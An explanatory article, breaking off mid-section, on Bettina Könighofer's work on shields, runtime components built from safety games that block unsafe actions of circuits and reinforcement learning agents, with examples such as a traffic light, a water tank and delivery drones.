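# Bettina Könighofer on shielding and formal methods for safe reinforcement learning

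## The first shields, for hardware too complex to verify

Bettina Könighofer, an assistant professor at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) in Austria, works on machine learning and formal methods. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program, a circuit or a controller meets its specification. She and her colleagues developed shielding, in which a small component, the shield, monitors a larger system while it runs and blocks or replaces only its unsafe actions. In her TU Graz profile, *Bettina Könighofer*, she describes her main research question as how to prove correctness for "systems that are too complex to be formally verified".

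Könighofer completed her doctorate at TU Graz under Roderick Bloem in 2020, led the TrustedAI group at Lamarr Security Research, and joined the TU Graz faculty in 2023, according to her biography in the lecture announcement *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (2026). In June 2026 the Austrian Science Fund gave her an ASTRA Award of €1 million over five years for a project on runtime verification, as TU Graz announced in *FWF ASTRA Award for Bettina Könighofer* (2026).

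The standard way to prove a hardware design correct is model checking, in which a program explores every state the design can reach and compares its behaviour with a specification. Engineers usually write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "whenever the first signal rises, the second rises within five steps". The search can take far too long for a large design, and a manufacturer that buys part of a chip from another firm may not have the source code for that part. Reactive synthesis instead generates the whole design from a specification, but the specification must be complete, and writing it can be as hard as building the design by hand.

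Runtime enforcement avoids both problems by correcting a system's behaviour while it runs instead of proving beforehand that it is correct. For a learning system, only the action it proposes next needs to be checked, so "the entire system does not have to be verified", as Könighofer told Baustädter (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a TU Graz article.

### Staying safe as a game

A shield enforces safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps. For example, once both roads at a crossing have had a green light at the same time, nothing that follows can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every waiting car gets a green light. No finite run can show that a liveness property has failed, because the good event may still come.

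In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) use the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells to explain the computation behind a shield. The drone is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually model such an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states and actions in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into 5B, where a building stands.

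If we remove the probabilities and let an opponent choose the wind, the MDP becomes a safety game, a two-player game in which the system tries to stay in safe states whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever.

An algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards. It starts with the unsafe states, here the cells with buildings, and adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set on the next move, whatever the agent does. Cell 4A joins in the first round, since the wind can push the drone into 5B whether the drone heads north or east. Each later round adds the cells from which the environment needs one more step to force a crash, until a round adds nothing. The remaining states form the winning region. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph. Although cell 4A contains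 no building, a drone that enters it can no longer guarantee its own safety, so a shield has to act before the drone flies there.

### Three rules for a traffic light

The first shields protected circuits. A circuit reads an input at every clock tick and has to produce an output in the same tick. Earlier enforcement methods halted a program at a violation, inserted or suppressed actions, or held actions in a buffer until they had turned out to be safe, and a circuit leaves no time for any of that. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis*, a paper for the 2015 TACAS conference whose other authors were Robert Könighofer and Chao Wang, presented the first method for this setting. Their example is a controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. It may contain car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, and three properties have to hold regardless:

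1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. When an emergency vehicle approaches, both roads have red.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

The first two properties concern a single moment, so a truth table is enough to enforce them. The input p is 1 when an emergency vehicle is coming, and the outputs h and f are 1 when the highway and the farm road have green lights. Four of the eight rows are forbidden, and the shield has to change only those. Bloem and colleagues used h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f. The shield lets the highway's green through unless an emergency vehicle is coming, and the farm road's green through unless an emergency vehicle is coming or the highway also has green. It has three logic gates and no memory.

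Property 3 depends on what the lights showed a step ago, so the shield needs memory. An automaton provides it with three states: highway green, farm road green and both red. Memory also makes correction harder, because the shield must now choose among several safe corrections without knowing what the controller will output next. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues show why this choice matters in *Shield synthesis* (2017), a longer journal paper, using a version of the crossing without an emergency signal. In the table, "rg" means red for the first road and green for the second.

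| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Output of shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Output of shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

Both shields correct the forbidden "gg" in step 2 and keep the crossing safe. Shield A gives green to the second road. When the controller then outputs green for the first road, the switch would break the rule about the red phase, so shield A has to override an output that would otherwise be fine. Shield B replaces "gg" with red for both roads. Either road may get green next, so shield B can return control after one step.

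A shield must also decide which state to assume the controller is in after an error. Bloem and colleagues have it track every state that a correct output could have led to. If the controller outputs "gg" while the farm road has green, the correct output might have been "rg" or "rr", so the shield tracks both resulting states. If the next output is "gr", the shield keeps only the state after "rr", since "gr" is legal only from there. Under this policy, which Bloem and colleagues call "innocent until proved guilty", the shield registers a second error only when an output is illegal in every state it still tracks.

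### How far a shield may deviate

Bloem and colleagues require a shield to be correct and to interfere as little as possible. Correctness means that the design and the shield together satisfy every listed property, whatever the design does. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only if a violation would otherwise become unavoidable, and then as little as possible. A circuit that showed red to both roads forever would satisfy all three traffic rules, so only the minimum interference requirement excludes it. This requirement also preserves the design's behavior where the properties don't cover it, such as the timing that keeps traffic flowing.

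A correction is "unavoidable" exactly when the output would take the system out of the winning region. Suppose a wrong output leads to a state in which the next input alone determines whether the system fails. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to correct the wrong output before anything bad happens.

To limit the deviation, Könighofer and her colleagues introduced k-stabilizing shields. After a wrong output, these shields may differ from the design for at most k consecutive steps, counting the step of the error. If a second violation occurs during this recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the properties but no longer keeps its deviations small. They justified this by assuming that violations are rare. A 1-stabilizing shield never enters the fail-safe mode, because it recovers within the step of the error.

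The procedure that computes the shield combines several automata into one safety game. One automaton tracks the states the design could be in and whether a recovery period is running, another records whether the shield's output differs from the design's, and a third checks the shield's output against the properties. The shield's opponent controls the inputs and the design's outputs. The shield loses if a property fails or if it deviates from the design outside a recovery period. A winning strategy, written as a circuit, is the finished shield. The software starts with k = 1 and raises k by one whenever no winning strategy exists. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of states in the properties' automaton, but it doesn't depend on the size of the design.

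The experiments confirmed that shields for a few simple properties are small and quick to compute. For the full traffic-light specification, the software produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the shield had 5 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 41 gates. The researchers attached it to a traffic-light controller in which they had planted two bugs. One switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car left at a rare moment, and the other turned only the highway light red for an emergency vehicle. In the test run, the shield corrected each error by changing a single output.

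A second test used an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection, in this case ARM's AMBA bus. The enforced property forbids any new access until a locked burst of four transfers has finished. The researchers made the arbiter miscount, so that it started the next burst a step early. The shield, with 4 latches and 77 gates, blocked the early start. The arbiter then waited for the end of a burst that had never begun before resuming normal service. Safety held throughout, but the bus lost a transfer slot, which the enforced property does not cover.

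For some properties, the time needed to build a shield and the shield's size rise steeply. Bloem and colleagues also ran the software on ten patterns that often occur in temporal-logic specifications, limiting the number of steps within which any liveness requirement had to be met. One pattern requires one event to occur before another. With a limit of 12 steps, its shield took 5.4 seconds to build and had 2,901 gates. With a limit of 16 steps, it took 377 seconds and had 13,140 gates. Another pattern, which only requires an event to occur within 256 steps, took 33 seconds and produced a shield with 134 gates. Könighofer and colleagues explained in their 2017 paper that the difference arises because an error leaves many states to track under some properties but only a few under others.

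### When no limit on recovery exists

In the stress test on the bus arbiter, synthesis failed to produce a k-stabilizing shield within an hour for three sets of properties. Bloem and colleagues attributed this to the number of states and signals. A drone case study then revealed a more fundamental problem. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019, first presented at a conference in 2016) describes a surveillance drone that flies between waypoints on a map. A human operator gives orders, planning software turns them into waypoints, and a shield checks each waypoint. One property requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two steps.

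If the operator wants the drone to stay at a waypoint inside the zone, the shield has to send it out after two steps, while the planner continues as if the drone were still there. The planner's next waypoint is adjacent to the assumed position but out of reach from the real one, so the shield has to deviate again to bring the drone closer. If the operator then changes the destination, the drone again lags behind the position the planner assumes. An unlucky sequence of legal orders can keep this going forever. No number k bounds the deviation, so no k-stabilizing shield exists.

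Humphrey and colleagues responded with admissible shields. Where some finite k can be guaranteed, an admissible shield guarantees the smallest one, as before. Where none can, it picks the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the design's later outputs helped. In the drone's case, the real position catches up with the assumed one once the operator lets the drone loiter briefly at one waypoint. The safety guarantee is the same in both cases, but the recovery guarantee is weaker in the second, which is reasonable when the operator has no wish to work against the shield. Admissible shields can also recover from further errors that occur during recovery.

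The 2017 paper reports that no k-stabilizing shield exists for the bus arbiter's three unsolved sets. The older software, which raised k after every failure up to a bound set by the user, would therefore have failed with any bound. Synthesizing admissible shields for the same sets took between 45 and 786 seconds. The table lists the number of steps to recovery and the synthesis time for the larger sets. The step counts in its last three rows are based on the assumption that the design's outputs help with recovery.

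| Arbiter properties | States | k-stabilizing shield, Bloem and colleagues | With fail-safe mode, Könighofer and colleagues | Without fail-safe mode, Könighofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 2 steps, 65 s | 2 steps, 65 s | 5 steps, 117 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 2 steps, 242 s | 2 steps, 242 s | 5 steps, 325 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | none after 3,600 s | 1 step, 45 s | 2 steps, 66 s |
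| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | none after 3,600 s | 2 steps, 98 s | 5 steps, 129 s |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | none after 3,600 s | 2 steps, 432 s | 5 steps, 786 s |

From these figures, the authors judged that the fail-safe mode saves too little time to justify giving up recovery after a second error. But in their other benchmark, for the pattern that requires one event before another with a limit of 12 steps, dropping the fail-safe mode raised the synthesis time from 5.4 to 168 seconds and the shield's size from 2,901 to 49,840 gates.

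Liveness properties remained a problem for both kinds of shield. A shield that interferes only when it must would put off enforcing a liveness property forever, since the good event can always come later. Its corrections can also destroy a liveness property that the design satisfied on its own. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an arbiter that repeatedly makes the mistake of granting two resources at once. If the shield always resolves the conflict in favour of the second resource, the first is never granted. To prevent this, they use a more elaborate game with an added winning condition, which requires the shielded output to satisfy the listed liveness properties if the design does. The shield still cannot create liveness that the design lacks.

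### Shielding a human operator

People can also give unsafe commands when they are tired, overworked or don't understand how the software will carry out an order. In the second half of the 2017 paper, Könighofer and colleagues shield the drone's operator directly. The hardware shields were post-shields, which replace an unsafe output after the system has chosen it. For the operator they used a pre-shield, then called "preemptive", which lists the safe waypoints before the operator chooses one. These are exactly the waypoints that keep the drone in the winning region.

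This design takes much less computation because the shield never has to compute what a wrong command should have been. For one set of four properties on a map with 15 waypoints, the admissible shield of Humphrey and colleagues took 307 seconds to compute. The pre-shield for the same set took 12.5 seconds on a faster computer, including the extra shields needed for explanations.

To explain to an operator why an option is greyed out, the software searches for an unsafe core, a smallest set of properties sufficient to rule out the action. It can also show a sequence of events that would lead from the action to a violation. The researchers built this into AMASE, a flight simulator for drones. In their example, the drone has spent two steps in the restricted zone. The shield removes every waypoint without a direct connection, then the two inside the zone. This leaves two ways out, and the screen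 shows why the other waypoints were removed. The paper reports synthesis times and this example, but no trial of whether operators understood the explanations or made better decisions.

### Certifying the shield in place of the design

Engineers call a component correct by construction if the procedure that generates it can only produce components that satisfy the specification. A proof about the procedure therefore covers every component it produces. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys enforcers of this type for learning systems. The case for them is even stronger there, because nobody knows in advance how a learning agent will behave and its choices are often random, so nobody can verify it beforehand even if it is safe.

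Bloem and colleagues noted in 2015 that a certification authority that wants assurance about a few critical properties can examine the shield, or the procedure that generated it, instead of the design. The traffic-light shield has 5 latches, so a model checker can go through all of its states, and the group's software can pass the shields it generates to a model checker. The certificate also remains valid if the design changes, because the proof doesn't refer to the design. According to her profile, Könighofer wants engineers to be able to use shields to certify their systems, in applications as demanding as urban driving and medical devices.

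Such a certificate covers only the listed properties, so someone still has to check that the list includes everything that matters. This is easier for a circuit, because the properties concern signals that the shield reads directly and the proof holds for every input. A learning agent in the physical world also needs a model of its environment, and the guarantee depends on that model being right.

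## Shielding a learning agent in the 2018 paper

A reinforcement learning agent learns what an action does by trying it, so during training it will also try unsafe actions. Developers often penalise each unsafe action with a negative reward. But the agent has to take the action before it receives the penalty, and even after training it isn't guaranteed to avoid the action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes further weaknesses of relying on the reward. The people who design the reward may overlook a detail, so that unsafe behaviour earns a high reward. The agent's policy, its learned rule for choosing actions, may also fail in situations it didn't encounter in training.

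*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem, Könighofer and three others, adapted the hardware shields to learning agents. They presented a revised version at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. They wanted the agent to learn the best policy it could while satisfying a temporal-logic safety specification both during and after training. The shield enforces the specification, and the agent learns everything else, such as how to save energy or drive smoothly. In her 2019 Prague talk *Shield Synthesis for AI*, Könighofer recommended keeping the shield's specification small and limiting it to critical aspects.

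Unlike the hardware shields, a shield for a physical task usually needs a model of the environment. Without one, it would have to assume that the water in a tank could jump from any level to any other within a second, and no valve controller could then prevent an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues call the model an abstraction. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must be conservative, meaning it allows everything the real environment can do and possibly things that never happen.

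### The water tank

In the paper's running example, a tank holds up to 100 litres of hot water. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, so an agent has to learn when to open the inflow valve. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

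In temporal logic, with G for "always" and X for "in the next second", the specification is:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

Under the third part, if the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it must stay closed for two more seconds, three in total. The fourth part is the same rule for opening.

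An automaton with six states represents this specification. In one state the valve is open and free to close, in another it is closed and free to open, and the other four count the seconds after a switch. The environment model has 100 states, one for each water level in litres. Pairing each automaton state with each model state gives 600 combinations. The safety game adds one error state for all violations and one "paradise state" for all behaviour outside the model, for a total of 602 states. The agent's opponent picks the next water level from those the model allows, and the agent opens or closes the valve.

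The solved game forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The automaton treats any level above 99 litres as a violation, and once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6 litres, from 93 to 99. The agent can then close the valve, which stops the level from rising further. A monitor that looked only one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

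The lower limit follows in the same way. After the valve closes, no water can flow in for three seconds, and the tank can lose 3 litres in that time. Levels below 1 litre count as violations, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Closing it at 3.5 litres might do no harm, since nobody may draw any water, but the shield blocks the action because the model allows for the full 3-litre loss.

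### Before or after the agent's choice

The solved game gives, for every state, the set of actions certain to keep the agent in the winning region. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) explains that a pre-shield and a post-shield use the same set. A pre-shield applies it before the agent chooses an action, and a post-shield applies it afterwards.

If the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, a pre-shield's list contains only "close". The learning algorithm must be able to use such a list. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Other algorithms may be hard to combine with a pre-shield. The 2017 preprint presents both kinds of shield, while the AAAI version covers only the post-shield.

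A post-shield would let the agent choose "open" at 95 litres and then replace it with "close". The agent doesn't have to know about the shield, so engineers can add one to an agent that is already trained. However, they have to decide which action should replace an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary but fixed safe action for each situation. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) let the user pick a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent values most.

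The agent can also submit a ranking of actions instead of a single one. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and it picks an action of its own only if every action in the ranking is unsafe.

Replacement also raises the question of what the agent should learn from the step. It always uses the reward it receives to update its estimate for the action that the shield executed. For the action it had wanted, Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

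- The agent assigns the unsafe action a punishment. It learns that the action is bad without ever having caused a violation.
- The agent assigns the unsafe action the same reward as the executed one. It then has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, which in practice always leads to a safe one.

The post-shield has to stay on after training in both cases. Punishments make unsafe choices less attractive but do not guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. With equal rewards, an optimal policy may well contain unsafe choices, because the agent has only experienced them with the shield in place. In their later article, Könighofer and colleagues warn that a post-shield can disrupt the association between an action and its reward, and they recommend tying the reward to the action the shield selected.

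Experiments by other groups don't settle which kind of shield is better for learning. Brorholt and colleagues found in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) that pre-shielding outperformed post-shielding, but they applied the post-shield only after training. Krasowski and colleagues compared methods that were active during training on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor. On average across five learning algorithms, replacing unsafe actions worked better than restricting the agent to safe ones. The timing of the post-shield may explain part of the disagreement, although the tasks also differed.

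### What the proofs assume

The paper proves that its shields are correct and interfere as little as possible, and it argues that learning algorithms still converge with a shield in place.

The correctness proof follows a run step by step from a starting state assumed to lie in the winning region. From every state in this region, whatever the environment does next, at least one action leads to another state in the region. The shield therefore always has an action to offer, and because it permits only such actions, the run never leaves the region, which by definition contains no violations. The proof holds for any agent, including a neural network of any size or an agent that chooses at random. It also assumes that the shield reads the situation correctly and that the model covers everything the environment does.

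The safety proof holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 20 litres in a second. The model allows a loss of at most 1 litre, so the game moves to the paradise state, where the agent has won for good. Alshiekh and colleagues don't require the agent to win against behaviour outside the model, because the opponent could then always drain the tank impossibly fast, and no action would ever count as safe. After the burst, the proof no longer applies, and a shield built exactly by this recipe permits every action, since no action can lose from the paradise state. Reaching that state reveals that the model is wrong, but Alshiekh and colleagues define no response.

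Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only when necessary. For any blocked action, the proof constructs a second environment that matches everything observed so far and gives every event allowed by the model a positive probability. In the game, the opponent could force a violation after the blocked action, and because the property is a safety property, it could do so within finitely many steps. In the constructed environment, such a violation has a positive probability whatever the agent does later. A shield that allowed the action could therefore not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model.

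"Minimal" is thus relative to the model. A coarser model allows more events, so the shield has to block more actions, including some that would be harmless in the real environment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that minimal interference may cause oscillations at the edge of the safe region, because the shield waits until the agent is about to do something unsafe.

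The convergence argument treats the environment and the shield as one larger MDP. Any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs will converge on this one to the best policy possible with the shield in place. The argument has two conditions. First, the shield must not change over time. If a post-shield chooses replacements at random, for example, the probabilities must stay fixed for each situation. Second, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. An agent that saw only the water level couldn't tell whether the valve was free to switch, so the same choice at the same level would sometimes take effect and sometimes not. The agent doesn't need the shield's state if the specification only restricts individual moments and the latest observation determines the model's state. A post-shield can protect an agent that knows nothing about it, but the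 convergence argument may then not apply.

### The experiments

The preprint reports experiments in four domains. The AAAI version replaces one of them, the Atari game Seaquest, with a small maze modelled on Pac-Man. The table covers both versions. Q-learning and SARSA are standard algorithms that estimate the long-term reward of each action in each state. A deep Q-network uses a neural network to make these estimates.

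| Task | Learner | Specification | Time to compute the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid, visiting regions in order | Q-learning | No crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | No crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, best path in only one of four variants |
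| Car driving clockwise around a block | Deep Q-network | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest | Deep Q-network | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not with enough oxygen and no divers aboard | Not reported | No violations, unchanged performance |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Never overflow or run dry, keep each valve setting for three seconds | Under 1 s | Same optimal policy, reached much sooner |
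| Pac-Man maze, 18 × 5 (AAAI version) | Approximate Q-learning | No collision with the ghost | Under 7 s | Game cleared from the first episode |

On the 9 × 9 grid, Könighofer and her coauthors also tested whether a large penalty could replace the shield, and found that it could not. The agent with the large penalty still committed violations, never reached the highest reward and learned no faster than the ordinary unshielded agent. The shielded agent submitted three ranked actions and received penalties for those the shield corrected. In the car experiment, the unshielded agent earned more reward over time but was still crashing at the end of the run.

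In the larger grid, how the authors connected the shield to the agent also mattered. They tried one or three ranked actions, each with and without a penalty for corrected choices. Only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path. But Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention improved training on their control tasks, so neither choice seems best for every problem.

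A shield can speed up learning because the agent spends more of its training in safe states, where it can make progress on the task. The agent can also learn more from each step. If all three of its ranked actions are unsafe, it can update its estimates for those three and for the action the shield executed instead. Könighofer and colleagues saw the same benefit in a later demonstration, in which a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone, modeled in the shield as trying to hit it. With a pre-shield, the agent committed no violations and learned to deliver packages much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually reached a similar reward. The authors add that a shield can also slow learning, because visits to unsafe states can help an agent generalize and understand its task.

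In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine, collects divers and must surface for air. Shielding prevented the violations but didn't change the agent's performance. The preprint therefore concludes that the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and in most cases learned better. The AAAI version omits Seaquest and concludes that learning improved in all scenarios.

The Seaquest agent saw only screen images, while the shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator's internal state. The experiment shows that a shield can protect an agent that learns from images, but not that the shield itself could work from images. A robot outside a simulator would have to estimate such values with sensors, and a wrong estimate could lead the shield to permit an unsafe action. The grid worlds were easy in another way, because the shield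 had a precise model of the grid.

### Earlier and independent work

In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that others had related ideas, and they place shielding within supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham set out in 1987. In that theory, a supervisor observes a system and forbids some of its events so that the system meets a specification, but it cannot force an event to happen. A pre-shield closely resembles such a supervisor because it only removes options, whereas a post-shield carries out an action of its own.

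Researchers had also combined reinforcement learning with temporal logic before 2017. Alshiekh and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Min Wen, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu, the last two of whom also co-wrote the shielding paper. Its method first computes a strategy that leaves several correct actions open, then uses learning to find the best among them. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the method doesn't work with function approximation, which lets agents such as deep Q-networks handle complex tasks.

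Fulton and Platzer presented the closest parallel at the same AAAI conference. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, describes justified speculative control, which they called the "first approach toward provably safe Reinforcement Learning". Könighofer and colleagues describe it as independent work. The two groups differ mainly in how they establish which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer describe the physical system with differential equations and use a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to check a proof that a set of control choices is safe. They can therefore treat position and speed as continuous quantities, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues divide them into finitely many states.

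Like the shield, Fulton and Platzer's method guarantees that the agent stays safe if the model is accurate. A monitor compares each observed movement with the model's equations, and after a mismatch the agent may try any action, including unverified ones. In a variant of the method, the agent then earns reward for steering back to states that the model describes. Under the strongest disturbances they tested, this variant reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

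Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control following another car. After 100,000 training steps, the policy from ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states. The policy from justified speculative control never crashed, but it braked too often and lost the car in front in 12,375 cases. It settled at a steady distance in the other 473 cases, compared with 72 for ordinary Q-learning.

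## Shields that allow limited risk or adapt to change

The shields for the traffic light and the water tank need a winning region, and some systems don't have one. Sensors and actuators rarely fail, but a failure can be catastrophic, so a model in which they never fail is too optimistic. In a safety game, however, the opponent could make them fail at every step, which might leave the agent with no safe action. Similarly, a drone can't rule out a collision if other aircraft fly erratically enough. In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues therefore keep the probabilities in the MDP and let the shield accept a small risk.

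### Limiting the risk of each action

A probabilistic shield has two settings, a horizon of h steps and a risk limit ε. An action is safe if an agent that takes it and then makes the safest possible choices has a probability of at most ε of reaching an unsafe state within h steps.

The horizon is finite because an event with even a tiny probability at every step will happen eventually. Without a horizon, the shield would be almost as restrictive as one that tolerates no risk. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

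Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within h steps, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The calculation starts with a horizon of zero and adds one step at a time:

```
x(s, h) = 1    if s is unsafe
x(s, 0) = 0    if s is any other state
risk(s, a, h) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)
x(s, h) = the smallest risk(s, a, h) over all actions a
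```

In the drone example, suppose the wind pushes the drone off course with probability 0.05. Flying east from cell 4A leads into a building with or without the wind, so the risk is 1. Flying north leads to 4B with probability 0.95 and into the building at 5B with probability 0.05, so the one-step risk is 0.05. The two-step risk of flying north is 0.05 + 0.95 · x(4B, 1). The safety game ruled out cell 4A, whereas a shield with h = 1 and ε = 0.05 would let the drone fly north from there. The running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

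The drone may still reach a state where every action exceeds the limit. The shield then needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the action with the lowest risk.

### A limit relative to the safest action

The first probabilistic shields instead limit an action's risk relative to that of the safest action available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues described them in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), a preprint of the 2020 conference paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk in that state. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 4%. A higher δ makes the shield stricter, while a higher ε makes the 2025 shield more permissive.

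A relative limit always leaves the agent at least one action, even when every action is dangerous. But if some action carries no risk, the shield blocks every risky action, for any positive δ.

Jansen and colleagues tested these shields on Pac-Man, with a horizon of ten steps. Their safety model left out which dots Pac-Man had eaten, since this doesn't affect whether a ghost can catch him. For the classic maze, this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. The table shows the share of games won during 300 training games.

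| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield still helped him survive longer, and in the largest maze it raised the average score from −129 to 340. In a second test, a forklift had to avoid other forklifts in a warehouse. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

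### How small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this in their 2025 article with a chain of states in which the agent makes four choices. Action A always leads safely to the next state. Action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps should be at most 0.1, so the agent can take B at most once.

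At the first state, the shield allows B because the total risk would be exactly 0.1 if the agent took A from then on. The same reasoning applies at the second, third and fourth states if the agent survives to reach them. An agent that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, even though the shield allowed every step.

The article considers two stricter rules:

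- The shield allows B only if the agent hasn't taken it before. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also restrict the agent because of past risks that did no harm.
- The shield never allows B. This works in the chain, but in other models it can block every action even though a safe way to behave exists.

Könighofer and colleagues choose the permissive rule and acknowledge that a shielded agent can exceed the limit. Jansen and colleagues' relative limit would always block B, because A carries no risk.

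Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no rule can solve this problem completely. A complete solution would keep every agent within the risk limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. Shields that tolerate no risk meet both requirements, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can meet both.

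The counterexample amounts to a coin flip that sends the agent into one of two rooms. In each room, the agent can leave safely or press a button that is certain to cause an accident, and the probability of an accident must not exceed 50%. An agent stays within this limit if it would press the button in only one of the rooms, but not if it would press it in both. Suppose the agent is in the first room and tries to press the button. If the shield allows this, it has to block the button in the second room, which interferes with an agent that would press only that one. If it blocks the first button, it interferes with an agent that would press only the first. Whether the shield should block the first button therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the second room, which it never entered.

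Heck and colleagues construct shields that give up part of one requirement. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest choices. In the chain, it allows B once but blocks it the second time, because the total would rise to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In the two rooms, it allows both buttons, since each adds only 50%. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the other room and blocks both buttons. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more actions than a zero-risk shield did.

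A third kind, the saturated shield, allows one button and blocks the other. It stays within the limit but would exceed it if it accepted even one more agent. Heck and colleagues prove that such shields always exist but give no algorithm for computing one directly. Instead, they start from a zero-risk shield and add choices from recorded runs, as long as the worst agent the shield would accept still meets the limit.

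In one delivery-drone test with a 20% risk limit, an agent trained only for reward had a 24% chance of reaching a bad state. A shield with a relative limit (which adds a fixed margin to the lowest risk instead of multiplying it) blocked nothing, so the chance stayed at 24%. The zero-risk shield allowed 21% of the agent's choices. The shield built from recorded runs allowed 66% and kept the risk at 20%, but it needs many recorded choices and has to track what the agent did earlier in the run.

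### A drone in the wind

The 2025 article includes a test with a hostile second drone, where the shield's guarantee was absolute, and a demonstration in which wind was the only danger to the delivery drone. Each grid cell had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5% probability of pushing the drone that way. Könighofer and colleagues used a horizon of 20 steps and compared limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 with unshielded training.

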